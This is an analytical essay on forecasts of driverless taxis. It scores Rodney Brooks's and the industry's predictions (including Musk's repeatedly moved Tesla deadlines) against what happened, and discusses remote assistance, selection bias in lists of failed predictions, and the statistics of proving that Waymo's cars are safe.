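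He wrote the dates in three forms. "NET 2025" means no earlier than 2025, so the prediction fails if the event happens in 2024. "BY 2031" means the event will have happened by 2031. "NIML" stands for "not in my lifetime", which he defined as not before 2050. Some predictions have both a NET and a BY date, which give a range of dates.

Brooks also explained how he chose the dates. If nobody had demonstrated a technology in the laboratory, he assumed it was a very long way off, and if only prototypes existed, he assumed it was still a long way off. If a version was already in wide use and mostly needed improving, it might come fairly soon, provided people wanted it. He admitted these rules could make him too optimistic. They would have led him to expect every internet connection to use IPv6, the newer addressing system, by about 2010, but at the end of 2017 IPv6 carried at most about a fifth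 of traffic.

His driving list has 18 predictions, including several about electric and flying cars. These are the ones that matter most for driverless taxis:

- The first driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and time of day: NET 2022.
- Such services, covering more ground, in ten major US cities: NET 2025.
- Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities: NET 2028.
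- A driverless taxi service in a major US city that picks people up and drops them off anywhere, even if only in a restricted area: NET 2032.

Brooks's predictions were far more specific than most public forecasts in 2018. He wrote down in advance a capability, a place and often a number of cities. But he gave no probabilities, and he is the only judge of whether each prediction came true.

Only one of Brooks's 18 driving predictions has a BY date. He expected a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizable area between 2027 and 2031. In the rest, he predicted only that something would not happen before a certain year, which comes true even if it never happens. On Brooks's own reading of what has happened since, someone who had written "not in my lifetime" beside every driving prediction would be doing about as well as he is. But he was arguing against people who said that driverless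 cars were imminent, and "no earlier than 2022" was a real bet against them.

### How the predictions turned out

Brooks colors each date once he thinks he can judge it. Green means the prediction was accurate, red means he was too pessimistic because the event came sooner than he had allowed, and blue means he was too optimistic. He reserved a lighter blue for NET dates that he had marked green but whose events had still not happened years later. This partly makes up for how easily a NET date counts as accurate.

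*Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) showed five green dates and no red ones across Brooks's three subjects. A later tally showed 14 green, one red and his first blue. By January 2026, he thought his predictions had held up "pretty well" but had been a little too optimistic overall. This amused him because many people had called him a pessimist in 2018.

He predicted, for example, that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of US car sales before 2027, and enthusiasts told him this was absurdly pessimistic. The share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. His prediction will be scored as correct, but anyone who had planned on 30 percent in 2027 would have been badly misled.

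The colors also don't show that Brooks was wrong about how driverless cars would arrive. In 2018 he expected freeway lanes for driverless cars only, pick-up points marked like bus stops, and districts closed to human drivers. He predicted that the first such lane would open no earlier than 2021, and none opened before then. Brooks (2021), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, called this prediction technically correct but conceded that he had thought such lanes were the way forward, and that nobody seemed to be working on them. Waymo instead put its cars into ordinary traffic. In mid-2026 he wrote that his hope of seeing a city ban human drivers from a large area by the early 2030s was in grave danger.

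In that post, written mid-year to clear old entries from his long tables, he also settled three driving predictions before their dates. He was confident that no city would close an area to human drivers before 2027, that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of sales before then, and that driverless taxis would not be in 50 big cities before 2028. To reach 50, Waymo would have had to increase its number of cities about fivefold during 2027. His remaining driving predictions have dates of 2031 or later.

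Brooks says he nearly made a wrong prediction about Bitcoin. Its price was above $12,000 at the end of 2017, which he thought was insane, and he almost predicted when it would fall to $200. He left this out because he knew nothing about pricing cryptocurrencies, and because a market that seemed irrational to him then might stay that way. He lists the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as a surprise. It had flown 46 times when he made his predictions, and 582 times eight years later. He does not list driverless taxis as a near-mistake or a surprise, though his critics would.

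### Whether a car with remote help is driverless

The critics' strongest example is Brooks's prediction that no driverless taxi service would pick people up and drop them off anywhere in a major city before 2032. In January 2025 Brooks acknowledged that Waymo had what looked and felt like such a service in San Francisco, eight years before his date. But he added that it was not what everyone had expected, because there were "humans in the loop". He introduced a new category, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened early but in a weaker form than people had promised. Self-driving taxis are his first example, and he still claims that his predictions of this kind were accurate.

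Brooks argues that the companies promised cars that would drive themselves and then changed what those words meant. Waymo relies on support agents whom passengers can call, on staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or turn left instead of right, and on gig workers who earn about $20 for jobs such as shutting a door a passenger left open. A taxi driver does all of this without help. Brooks thinks that paying these people weakens the main business case for removing the driver.

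Critics reply that no service could meet his standard. If any help from a person disqualifies a car, then a car that got human advice once in a thousand miles would still fail, and Waymo could satisfy him only by cutting its cars off from the network.

The 2018 post does not settle this, because Brooks did not mention remote staff in it. He first ruled them out a year later, when he wrote that driverless meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely". Waymo had not yet begun carrying passengers in Chandler without a driver, so he did not add the condition to excuse a prediction that had already failed. But the condition seems to have become stricter since then, because operating a car is more than advising it, and by 2021 he wanted reporters to ask whether anyone could even give a stuck car a point to drive to. He may have meant this from the start, but readers of the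 original prediction could not have known.

Two things Brooks did write in 2018 support his case better. He wrote that the service must offer "arbitrary" pick-up and drop-off points, as Uber and ordinary taxis do. When he took about two dozen Waymo rides in San Francisco in 2025, Waymo chose where to pick him up and rarely dropped him at his house. One night in August 2026, it left him somewhere else even though he had spent more than 20 minutes talking to customer support. He also wrote that his milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" and that the real test was whether the owners made money. He puts Waymo's revenue at about $350 million a year, but that doesn't show whether it makes a profit.

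His claim about remote help depends partly on how often the cars need it. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed it happened every few miles. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies for the rate that spring, and all of them refused to answer. The California figures are the best public evidence so far. They show that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 stops for every 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, and about four for every 100 rides. If these stops cover all remote help, it is something like fifty times rarer than the rate Brooks gave. They may not cover all of it, because staff could also answer a question without the car stopping.

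Waymo's staffing offers a rough check on how often its cars need help. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time, or one for every 43 cars. Together they worked 70 × 24 × 7 = 11,760 hours a week, while the cars drove about four million miles. If a car had needed help every three miles, the agents would have received about 1.3 million requests a week, or one every 32 seconds for each agent. At the California rate, each agent would have handled fewer than two an hour. The first workload seems too heavy to be believable and the second too light, even if Waymo keeps spare staff for emergencies, so the true rate is probably somewhere in between.

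Whether a car counts as self-driving also depends on what the remote staff do. Waymo describes a system in which the car sends staff a question and can reject the answer. SAE classes such advice as remote assistance rather than remote driving. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents could move a stopped car. Level 4 requires a car to reach safety without a person taking over, and a car that asks for advice can still do this, though Brooks says that relying on such advice falls short of what Level 4 promises.

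Advice can still cause an accident or a traffic jam. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Brooks's most persuasive example is the power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is safe. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited in the road and blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended the service. An average over ordinary days doesn't show how much the cars need people on a day like that.

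In his mid-2026 post, Brooks relaxed his terms for the 50-city prediction to accept services like Waymo's, which use remote help, saying the world had changed since 2018. The prediction looked safe under either set of terms. He has not relaxed the terms of his 2032 prediction, where doing so would count against him. The table shows how his four taxi predictions come out under each definition.

| Prediction | Brooks's date | If remote assistance is allowed | If it is not |
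|---|---|---|---|
| First service in a major US city | NET 2022 | Right, unless Chandler counts as a major city | Right |
| Ten major US cities | NET 2025 | Right, because Waymo passed ten in 2026 | Right |
| 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere | NET 2032 | Too pessimistic by about eight years, unless Waymo's choice of stopping place disqualifies it | Undecided |

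The prediction in the first row is more impressive than Brooks allows. Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, at night and only in good weather. This was close to the limited service he had described, and it came in the first year he had thought possible. He refuses to count it because Cruise later admitted that staff intervened a few percent of the time. (His 2026 tables give the date as 2021, but the result is the same.) The argument over remote assistance therefore affects only the 2032 prediction. The critics have the better case on that one, because someone in San Francisco in 2024 could order a car and ride across the city with nobody at the wheel, and few people reading Brooks in 2018 would have thought he expected this so soon.

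## The dates promised for self-driving cars and what happened

Brooks wrote his list to answer people who said self-driving cars would arrive soon. Many of them worked for companies that were building the cars or planned to use them, and several named 2020 or 2021. The table lists some of the best-known claims and what existed at each deadline.

| Who and when | The claim | Deadline | What existed then |
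|---|---|---|---|
| General Motors, 1939 | Automated cars will carry people between cities and suburbs | About 1960 | Concept cars designed to follow a wire in the road |
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will experience self-driving cars within a number of years you can count on one hand | 2017 | Waymo rides for selected people near Phoenix, with an employee at the wheel |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His team is committed to making sure his 11-year-old son never needs a driving license | Late 2019 | A small Waymo service near Phoenix, mostly with employees at the wheel |
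| Baidu, 2015 | Self-driving cars for Chinese consumers | 2020 | Baidu taxis with safety staff in a few cities |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Human drivers for nearly all rides |
| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced driverless cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | None |
| Honda, 2017 | A Level 3 car on the market | 2020 | None until March 2021 |
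| General Motors, 2018 | Mass-produced driverless cars with no steering wheel or pedals | 2019 | Test cars with staff inside |

The 1939 claim comes from Futurama, a General Motors ride at the New York World's Fair that showed visitors the world 20 years in the future. *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While* (Rinehart, 2024) describes GM's later Firebird II, a titanium concept car meant to steer by signals from a wire under the road. Futurama had a fairly clear date, but it advertised a new kind of highway as much as a new kind of car, and GM never had to say how likely any of it was.

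Brin, Google's co-founder, made his prediction in September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on self-driving cars. Waymo met his deadline if riding with an employee at the wheel counts as experiencing a self-driving car. If the driver's seat has to be empty, his date was about three years too early, because Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020. Urmson, who ran Google's project, was describing a goal when he talked about his son, though his audience could easily have heard it as a forecast.

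### How old claims get bolder

People who collect old predictions often overstate them. Rinehart writes that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in 2013 that the company would be making self-driving cars by 2016. Musk actually said that within three years Tesla should be able to automate 90 percent of miles driven. That prediction was still wrong, but a car that drove itself only on motorways could have fulfilled it.

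Rinehart also reports that Business Insider expected 10 million autonomous vehicles on the road by 2020. Gizmodo's own 2021 list of failed predictions adds that Business Insider did not expect all of them to be fully autonomous. Rinehart writes of Baidu "offering" self-driving cars to consumers, while Gizmodo writes of it "selling" them. A taxi service might count as offering the cars but not as selling them. Only Gizmodo mentions that Ford's cars without steering wheels were to be robotaxis. Ford would have found it much easier to run those in part of one city than to sell a car that could go anywhere.

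Lyft's claim is easier to judge because Zimmer, then its president, named a share of rides, a capability and a period. He was plainly wrong. Lyft gave up its self-driving project in 2021, the year when most of its rides were supposed to be autonomous. Uber had disposed of its project in 2020, and Ford and Volkswagen stopped backing their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022.

### Honda's near miss

Honda came much closer to its date. In 2017 it expected to have a Level 3 car on the market by 2020, and it released its Legend with a Level 3 system in March 2021. Gizmodo called this three months late and congratulated the company. Honda's target was modest, because a Level 3 car can hand control back to its driver. Honda also leased only 100 of the cars, in Japan, with a system that drove them in slow motorway traffic.

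Rinehart also mentions Honda, but as one of the companies that said they would be "pumping out" self-driving cars by 2020. Someone scoring that version would record a complete failure. Even with Gizmodo's more careful version, a strict yes-or-no test would score Honda the same as Lyft, since both missed their deadlines. The difference mattered to anyone who had to plan around the date, because Honda was late by less than a tenth of the time it had allowed itself, while Lyft's forecast still hasn't come true.

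Gizmodo praised one other forecast, which came from consultants rather than a carmaker. In 2017 McKinsey expected Level 4 vehicles to appear within five years, at first only for particular uses in particular places, and warned that proving them safe might take years. Waymo's service in Chandler fits that description well.

### Musk's dates for Tesla

Musk has given so many dates that we can follow how they changed. The table shows the horizon of each of his main claims about self-driving cars, measured from when he made the claim to the end of the period he named. Each square stands for about six months. The October 2026 date came from Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI.

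| Stated | Claim | Deadline | Horizon in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sep 2013 | Teslas automate 90 percent of miles | Sep 2016 | ■■■■■■ 36 |
| Oct 2014 | People can sleep until they reach their destination | 2023 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ 110 |
| Oct 2015 | Full autonomy | Oct 2018 | ■■■■■■ 36 |
| Dec 2015 | Complete autonomy | Dec 2017 | ■■■■ 24 |
| Apr 2017 | A driver can sleep at the wheel | Apr 2019 | ■■■■ 24 |
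| Nov 2018 | Full self-driving as a general solution | End of 2019 | ■■ 14 |
| Apr 2019 | Over a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | ■■■ 20 |
| Jul 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 complete | End of 2020 | ■ 6 |
| Jan 2021 | The car drives more reliably than a person | End of 2021 | ■■ 11 |
| Apr 2022 | Ability equal to a human driver's | End of 2022 | ■ 8 |
| May 2023 | Full autonomy | End of 2023 | ■ 7 |
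| Oct 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | End of 2025 | ■■ 14 |
| Jul 2025 | Autonomous taxis for half the US population | End of 2025 | ■ 5 |
| Apr 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | End of 2026 | ■ 8 |
| Oct 2026 | Unsupervised driving in customers' cars | Mid-2027 | ■ 8 |
| Dec 2026 | Unsupervised driving works everywhere on Earth | End of 2027 | ■■ 13 |

Tesla missed every one of these deadlines that has passed. The most interesting miss is the claim from October 2014, because it had by far the longest horizon, nine years. Musk said "we" would achieve self-driving that let a passenger fall asleep and wake up at the destination. By 2023 people could do that in a Waymo in parts of Phoenix, so he was about right if he meant the industry. A year after the 2014 claim, he had cut the horizon to three years.

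Some of his narrower promises came true. In October 2014 he expected Tesla to automate motorway driving the next year, and the company released its Autopilot system in October 2015. In June 2025 he said a new Tesla would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by June 28, and it did. Tesla also began making the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi with no steering wheel or pedals, in April 2026 as he had said it would, though very slowly. In January 2025 he promised to open an unsupervised taxi service in Austin by June (Fortune, 2025). The service opened on June 22, but with an employee in the front passenger seat of each car, so Tesla met the deadline with a supervised service. Each of these promises concerned a single event or a limited product, and none required a car that could drive on any road.

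In 2016 Elon Musk said that by the end of 2017 a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York without anyone touching the controls or plugging it in to charge. In February 2018 he thought it would take three to six more months. Brown's *How Elon Musk, Waymo, and Uber All Over-Promised on Autonomous Driving* reports that later that year he conceded that a general solution that works well everywhere was "extremely difficult". A reader quoted in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* thinks that a Tesla made the trip about nine years after the promise, with people plugging it in.

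### A date that stays about a year away

When a project is on schedule, the time left until it is finished falls by one year every year. The time left until Musk's promised date for self-driving cars fell more slowly than that at first, from three years in 2015 to 14 months in November 2018, and then it stopped falling. In December 2026 his date was still 13 months away, because he had moved it from the end of 2019 to the end of 2027.

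Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, writes that Tesla has given "end of next year" as its date for self-driving cars every year for a decade. This exaggerates slightly, because the early dates were further away and several later ones were for the end of the same year. But since 2018 the promised date has been, on average, a little under a year away, with no downward trend.

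A listener learns very little from a date like this. A statement is evidence only if the speaker is more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. Probability theory puts this in terms of odds:

odds after hearing it = odds before × P(he says "within a year" | it is near) / P(he says "within a year" | it is far off)

If Musk would say "within a year" whether Tesla was one year from finishing or ten, his saying it doesn't change the odds of either. It is no reason to believe the date, or to think the technology is far away. If Tesla does succeed, his last prediction will be correct, but it will sound the same as the earlier ones.

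Someone who thinks the wait for self-driving cars follows an exponential distribution can honestly predict the same remaining wait every year. But if the average wait were one year, the chance of still waiting after eight years would be e^(−8), or about 1 in 3,000. A person who believed in that average in 2018 should have given it up well before 2026.

Musk's remarks to investors in April 2026 suggest one way the date keeps moving. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026) reports that he called the current software the last piece of the puzzle, then said it made no sense to use it without supervision on a large scale when Tesla knew of major improvements to come in version 15. Electrek objects that software developers always know of improvements to come, so a company that waits for them will wait forever. This is a little unfair, since Musk was talking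 about changes that would make the cars significantly safer, and waiting for those is reasonable. But he had also made large claims for versions 12 and 14.

He had set a different condition in January 2026, when he said that Tesla needed 10 billion miles of driving data before it could safely remove supervision. The fleet had nearly reached that total by April, but the date for unsupervised driving still moved back by six months. In April he guessed that customers would get it "probably in the fourth quarter". Electrek's *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (2026) reports that in October Elluswamy put it at "somewhere around Q2 next year".

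Some progress doesn't show in the horizons. In 2018 Musk promised a general solution, while in April 2026 he promised a gradual release, one area at a time, as Tesla confirmed that each was safe. A company that keeps naming dates a year away but promises something more realistic each time may be getting closer. In December 2026, however, Musk went back to promising a release everywhere at once.

### What Tesla was running by the end of 2026

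In July 2025, a month after the Austin service opened, Musk said that Tesla would "probably" offer autonomous rides to "probably half the population" of the United States by the end of the year. He called this a goal that depended on regulators. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla’s once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026), a Reuters report, leaves out both uses of "probably", so this is another claim that sounds more certain in the retelling. Even with the hedges, the prediction was far off. At the end of 2025 Tesla carried passengers in parts of Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, where about 3 percent of Americans live, and it still had an employee in every taxi.

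Tesla began removing the employees from some Austin cars in January 2026. By July, paying customers had traveled 2.5 million miles in its taxis, with a safety monitor or driver aboard for about 85 percent of that distance. The other 380,000 miles had no monitor in the car, but not all of them were unsupervised, because Tesla sometimes had staff follow in another car, as Brooks noted.

Tesla claimed that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). This proves little about their safety, partly because Tesla decides which incidents are notable. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles. At that rate, an average driver would have about a 47 percent chance (e^(−0.76)) of driving 380,000 miles without one.

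The total then grew quickly, reaching 1 million miles by September 3, according to *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026). By the end of that month it was nearly 3.2 million kilometers, or about 2 million miles, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). On December 2 Tesla announced that its taxis had passed 10 million "autonomous miles", but it did not say whether this included miles with an employee aboard (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

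Another reader quoted by CleanTechnica had predicted that Tesla would soon boast about 10 million miles, most of them driven near San Francisco with a person at the wheel. To get from 2 million to 10 million driverless miles in nine weeks, Tesla's total would have had to grow by about 20 percent a week. Su reports weekly growth of at least 10 percent in the autumn, so all 10 million miles could be driverless, but nobody outside Tesla can tell from the announcement.

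In January 2026 Musk expected fully autonomous Teslas in a quarter to a half of the United States by the end of the year, and in April he hoped for "a dozen or so states". By early December Tesla ran taxis with no employee aboard in eight cities in Texas and Florida. The service had grown much faster than in 2025 but was still far short of his forecasts. Roughly a tenth of Americans live in or around the eight cities, and in most of them the service covers only part of the area. Waymo had driven more than 220 million autonomous miles by the end of March.

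Musk's 2019 prediction of a million robotaxis in 2020 looks even worse. As of December 4, 2026, Texas had authorized 1,958 Tesla vehicles to operate without a driver. In April 2026, Musk confirmed that cars with Hardware 3, the computer Tesla was installing in 2019, "simply do not have the capability" for unsupervised driving. Their owners would need a new computer and new cameras. This weakens a possible defense of his prediction, that he meant cars customers already owned, which Tesla would turn into taxis by updating their software. On the October call, Tesla skipped a question from shareholders about when Hardware 3 owners would learn whether the upgrade was free.

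Musk also said in July 2025 that owners would be able to add their own cars to Tesla's taxi network in 2026. He was "not sure when next year, but confidently next year" (Mathews, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla will start adding vehicles it doesn’t directly own*). Digital Trends' *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (2026) gives the new target as the second quarter of 2027. Tesla will miss the 2026 date too unless it beats the new target by several months.

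### Ninety-nine percent confident

On December 3, 2026, Musk told shareholders that he was 99 percent confident that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year". Unlike nearly all his earlier claims, this one has a date and a probability, but it lacks a test. trend.at's *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (2026) reports that he said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work worldwide in 2027, but that its availability would depend on regulators. If most countries still forbid driverless Teslas in January 2028, Musk could say that the software works and that governments are holding it back. With few driverless cars in those countries, it would be hard to prove him wrong.

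Musk could make the claim testable by naming ten countries and saying how far a car will drive in each, on roads someone else chooses, before a person has to step in. At the same meeting, he was more cautious about the near term. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, quotes him saying that Tesla had to "be careful about the expansion" and that it had been "a little bit slow" to sell Cybercabs. In October, Tesla had said it was trying to get Cybercabs to customers by the end of 2026. They still run only inside set areas.

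Musk was "certain" in February 2019 that Tesla would finish the features of full self-driving that year. He was "very confident" about robotaxis two months later, "confident" about Level 5 in July 2020 and "highly confident" in January 2021. If each claim had a 90 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance of all four being wrong would be 1 in 10,000. They weren't independent, because anyone who badly underestimates how hard driving is will get all four wrong for the same reason. The latest claim could depend on the same mistake, which is a reason to doubt it too. Musk admitted in 2023 that he had been wrong before, and in 2024 that he tended to be "a little optimistic with time frames".

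Investors sued over his statements about self-driving, but in September 2024 a federal judge dismissed the suit, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were corporate "puffery", meaning vague optimism. The number of miles the cars drive with nobody supervising them, and the number of places where they do so, would be better evidence for judging the December claim than the 99 percent.

### Why a list of failures has no failure rate

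Neither Rinehart nor Gizmodo provides evidence that companies nearly always miss their dates, because both looked for predictions that had failed and did not count the ones that came true. Most rows in the table of company claims above come from these two sources, so the table has the same bias.

A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose companies made 200 dated claims about self-driving cars, and half came true. A writer looking for embarrassing predictions includes 20 percent of the failures and 2 percent of the successes. The list will contain 20 failures and 2 successes, so 91 percent of its entries are failures, although the real rate was 50 percent. In general, if f is the true failure rate, a the chance that a failure gets onto the list and b the chance that a success does, then

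share of failures on the list = fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

A reader sees only the share on the left, and cannot work out f without knowing how much more likely the writer was to include a failure than a success. If the writer includes no successes, b is zero and the share is 100 percent, whatever the true rate is.

*Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, on the satirical website MuskOmeter, is fairer than most lists because it records successes. Of the 94 predictions it lists, 8 came true on time, 14 came true late, 5 partly came true, 46 failed and 21 are pending. The site gives Musk an accuracy of 24 percent, which matches the 73 settled predictions if late and partial successes count half. But readers can submit predictions, and people are more likely to remember a million robotaxis that never arrived than a factory that opened on time. The 24 percent covers only predictions that readers submitted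 or the editors noticed, so his real rate could be higher or lower.

The site also reports that when Musk's promises are late, they take about twice as long as he said. This average can only include promises whose arrival date is known, so it cannot count the worst delays in full until they end. In October 2015, Musk expected full autonomy within three years, and after more than eleven it has still not arrived.

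Another problem with counting statements is that Musk's repeated claims about full autonomy are mostly one belief, which he restated as each deadline passed. Counting every restatement makes his record look worse than counting the belief once, and it favors a company that announced one bad date and then stayed quiet.

Cautious forecasts rarely make it onto these lists. In 2018 the chip designer Arm said that carmakers might not produce fully autonomous cars for consumers until as late as 2027, as Brown reported. That forecast has held up well so far, so nobody looking for broken promises would have a reason to collect it. To find out how often the industry's dates are wrong, someone would have to choose the predictions without knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every date for a self-driving product that carmakers gave investors in 2016.

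## Why a working demonstration says little about the date of a reliable product

Some people who expected self-driving cars within a few years had already ridden in one that worked. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving team from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that the car drove perfectly and that he had thought the technology was very close. Waymo's first driverless service for the public opened about six years after his ride.

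A perfect ride is weak evidence that a car is reliable, because an unreliable car will usually produce one too. A car that averages one dangerous mistake every 100 miles will finish a 10-mile ride without one about 90 percent of the time (e^(−10/100)). A car that averages one every 100 million miles will almost always do so. A perfect ride therefore raises the odds that the passenger is in the second car rather than the first by only about 10 percent, even though the second is a million times more reliable.

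### Learning to handle rare events

A test car encounters red lights and parked vans thousands of times in its first months, so engineers soon have plenty of examples to train it on and can quickly tell whether a change has helped. Most of the remaining failures come from a very large number of different rare events.

Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews 78 crashes, reported over seven months, in which a driverless Waymo was present and someone was hurt or an airbag went off. Other drivers caused most of them. Some of the rest would have been hard to foresee. In Arizona, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked, ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes. In San Francisco, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway that the company had not cleared it to use, and it stopped in the lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV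 trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

For each kind of event, engineers need to collect examples, write a fix, and test that the fix works without making the car worse at something else. That last step can be difficult. In 2023, a Cruise car hit a woman, stopped, and then dragged her as it pulled over to the side of the road. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have since changed its software to keep its cars still after a crash, but that rule would be wrong for a car that had stopped on someone's foot.

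Some problems also remain after a first attempt to fix them, as Hawkins reports of Waymo in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles* (2026). Others appear only when the cars go somewhere new. In November 2026, less than four months after Waymo returned its cars to freeways, California ordered them off, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Waymo said the reason was recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

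Rare events slow progress, as a simplified example shows. Suppose a car fails at each kind of event in this table until its engineers have seen that kind once and fixed the failure.

| How often each kind turns up | Number of kinds | Failures they cause together |
|---|---|---|
| Once every 10,000 miles | 10 | One every 1,000 miles |
| Once every million miles | 100 | One every 10,000 miles |
| Once every 100 million miles | 1,000 | One every 100,000 miles |

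After a few tens of thousands of miles, the engineers have seen nearly everything in the first row, and the car fails about a tenth as often. To cut failures by another nine-tenths, they have to deal with the second row, which takes about 100 times as many miles and ten times as many fixes. The third row takes 100 times as many miles again. Someone who saw only the first tenfold improvement would expect the second to come just as quickly.

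A company can partly make up for this by driving more. Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, more than twice its total nine months earlier. The June total was about 50 million miles higher than the one Waymo had reported for the end of March. At that quarterly pace, it would take about 130 years to multiply the total by 100. Engineers can also test events in simulation, but only events that someone has thought of.

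### How many miles it takes to prove that a car is safe

Even a car that never fails has to drive a long way to prove it. If a car fails at a rate of r per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is about e^(−rn). To show with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below r, the car has to drive so far without failing that a car with rate r would have had only a 5 percent chance of doing the same:

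e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Driving 3,000 miles without a failure is enough to show that a car fails no more than once per 1,000 miles. The best-known use of this rule is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organization RAND. The report took the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, and found that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to do that. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate was no worse, and the same cars could drive that far in two months.

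A single death would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers can take far longer than proving that they are at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the cars were 20 percent safer, they would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing it, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years.

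*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, including RAND's, rely on the normal distribution, or bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This matters little for the 11 billion figure, because about 99 people would die over that distance, enough for the bell curve to work well. But for a car 80 percent safer than a human driver, RAND's formula requires only about 177 million miles, which can't be right, since even a car with no deaths needs 275 million.

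A more basic objection is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one researcher argues that no company would build a self-driving car without many precautions, so the driving should be judged by how much it adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. For example, suppose engineers have good reason to be 90 percent sure that a car causes a tenth as many deaths per mile as human drivers, and think that otherwise it causes just as many. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 96 percent sure. That is much less driving than 275 million miles, but the result is reliable only if the initial 90 percent estimate is.

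RAND concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since driven nearly 275 million miles, almost all of them after it opened its service. Such proof therefore comes years after the launch, if at all. To predict the launch, a forecaster has to judge how much unproven risk a company and its regulators will accept, which cannot be calculated from miles.

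### What Waymo's safety record can show

Waymo publishes its crash rates beside those of human drivers on similar streets in the same five areas. The table shows Waymo's rates through June 2026 as approximate numbers of crashes.

| Severity of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% fewer |
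| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Death | No separate figure | No separate figure | Too few miles to tell |

The evidence on injuries is strong, and an independent study supports it. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, reports that the cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them to the police. The study covers only about 50 million driverless miles, up to 2024.

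The results for single cities show how the 3/r rule works. Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in either Los Angeles or Atlanta, so in both cities its rate of such crashes was 100 percent lower than that of human drivers. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, and the chance that a driver of average safety would have had none is about 1 in 20,000. In Atlanta, where Waymo had driven only 8.6 million miles, human drivers would have had about two. A driver of average safety would have had none about 15 percent of the time, so the Atlanta result is only weak evidence that Waymo is safer.

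Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. At the national rate, about three people would have died over 271 million miles. It is also unclear which deaths to count. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car, which killed him. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's software may have done nothing wrong in either case. But the national rate includes every death regardless of fault, so leaving these out would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor.

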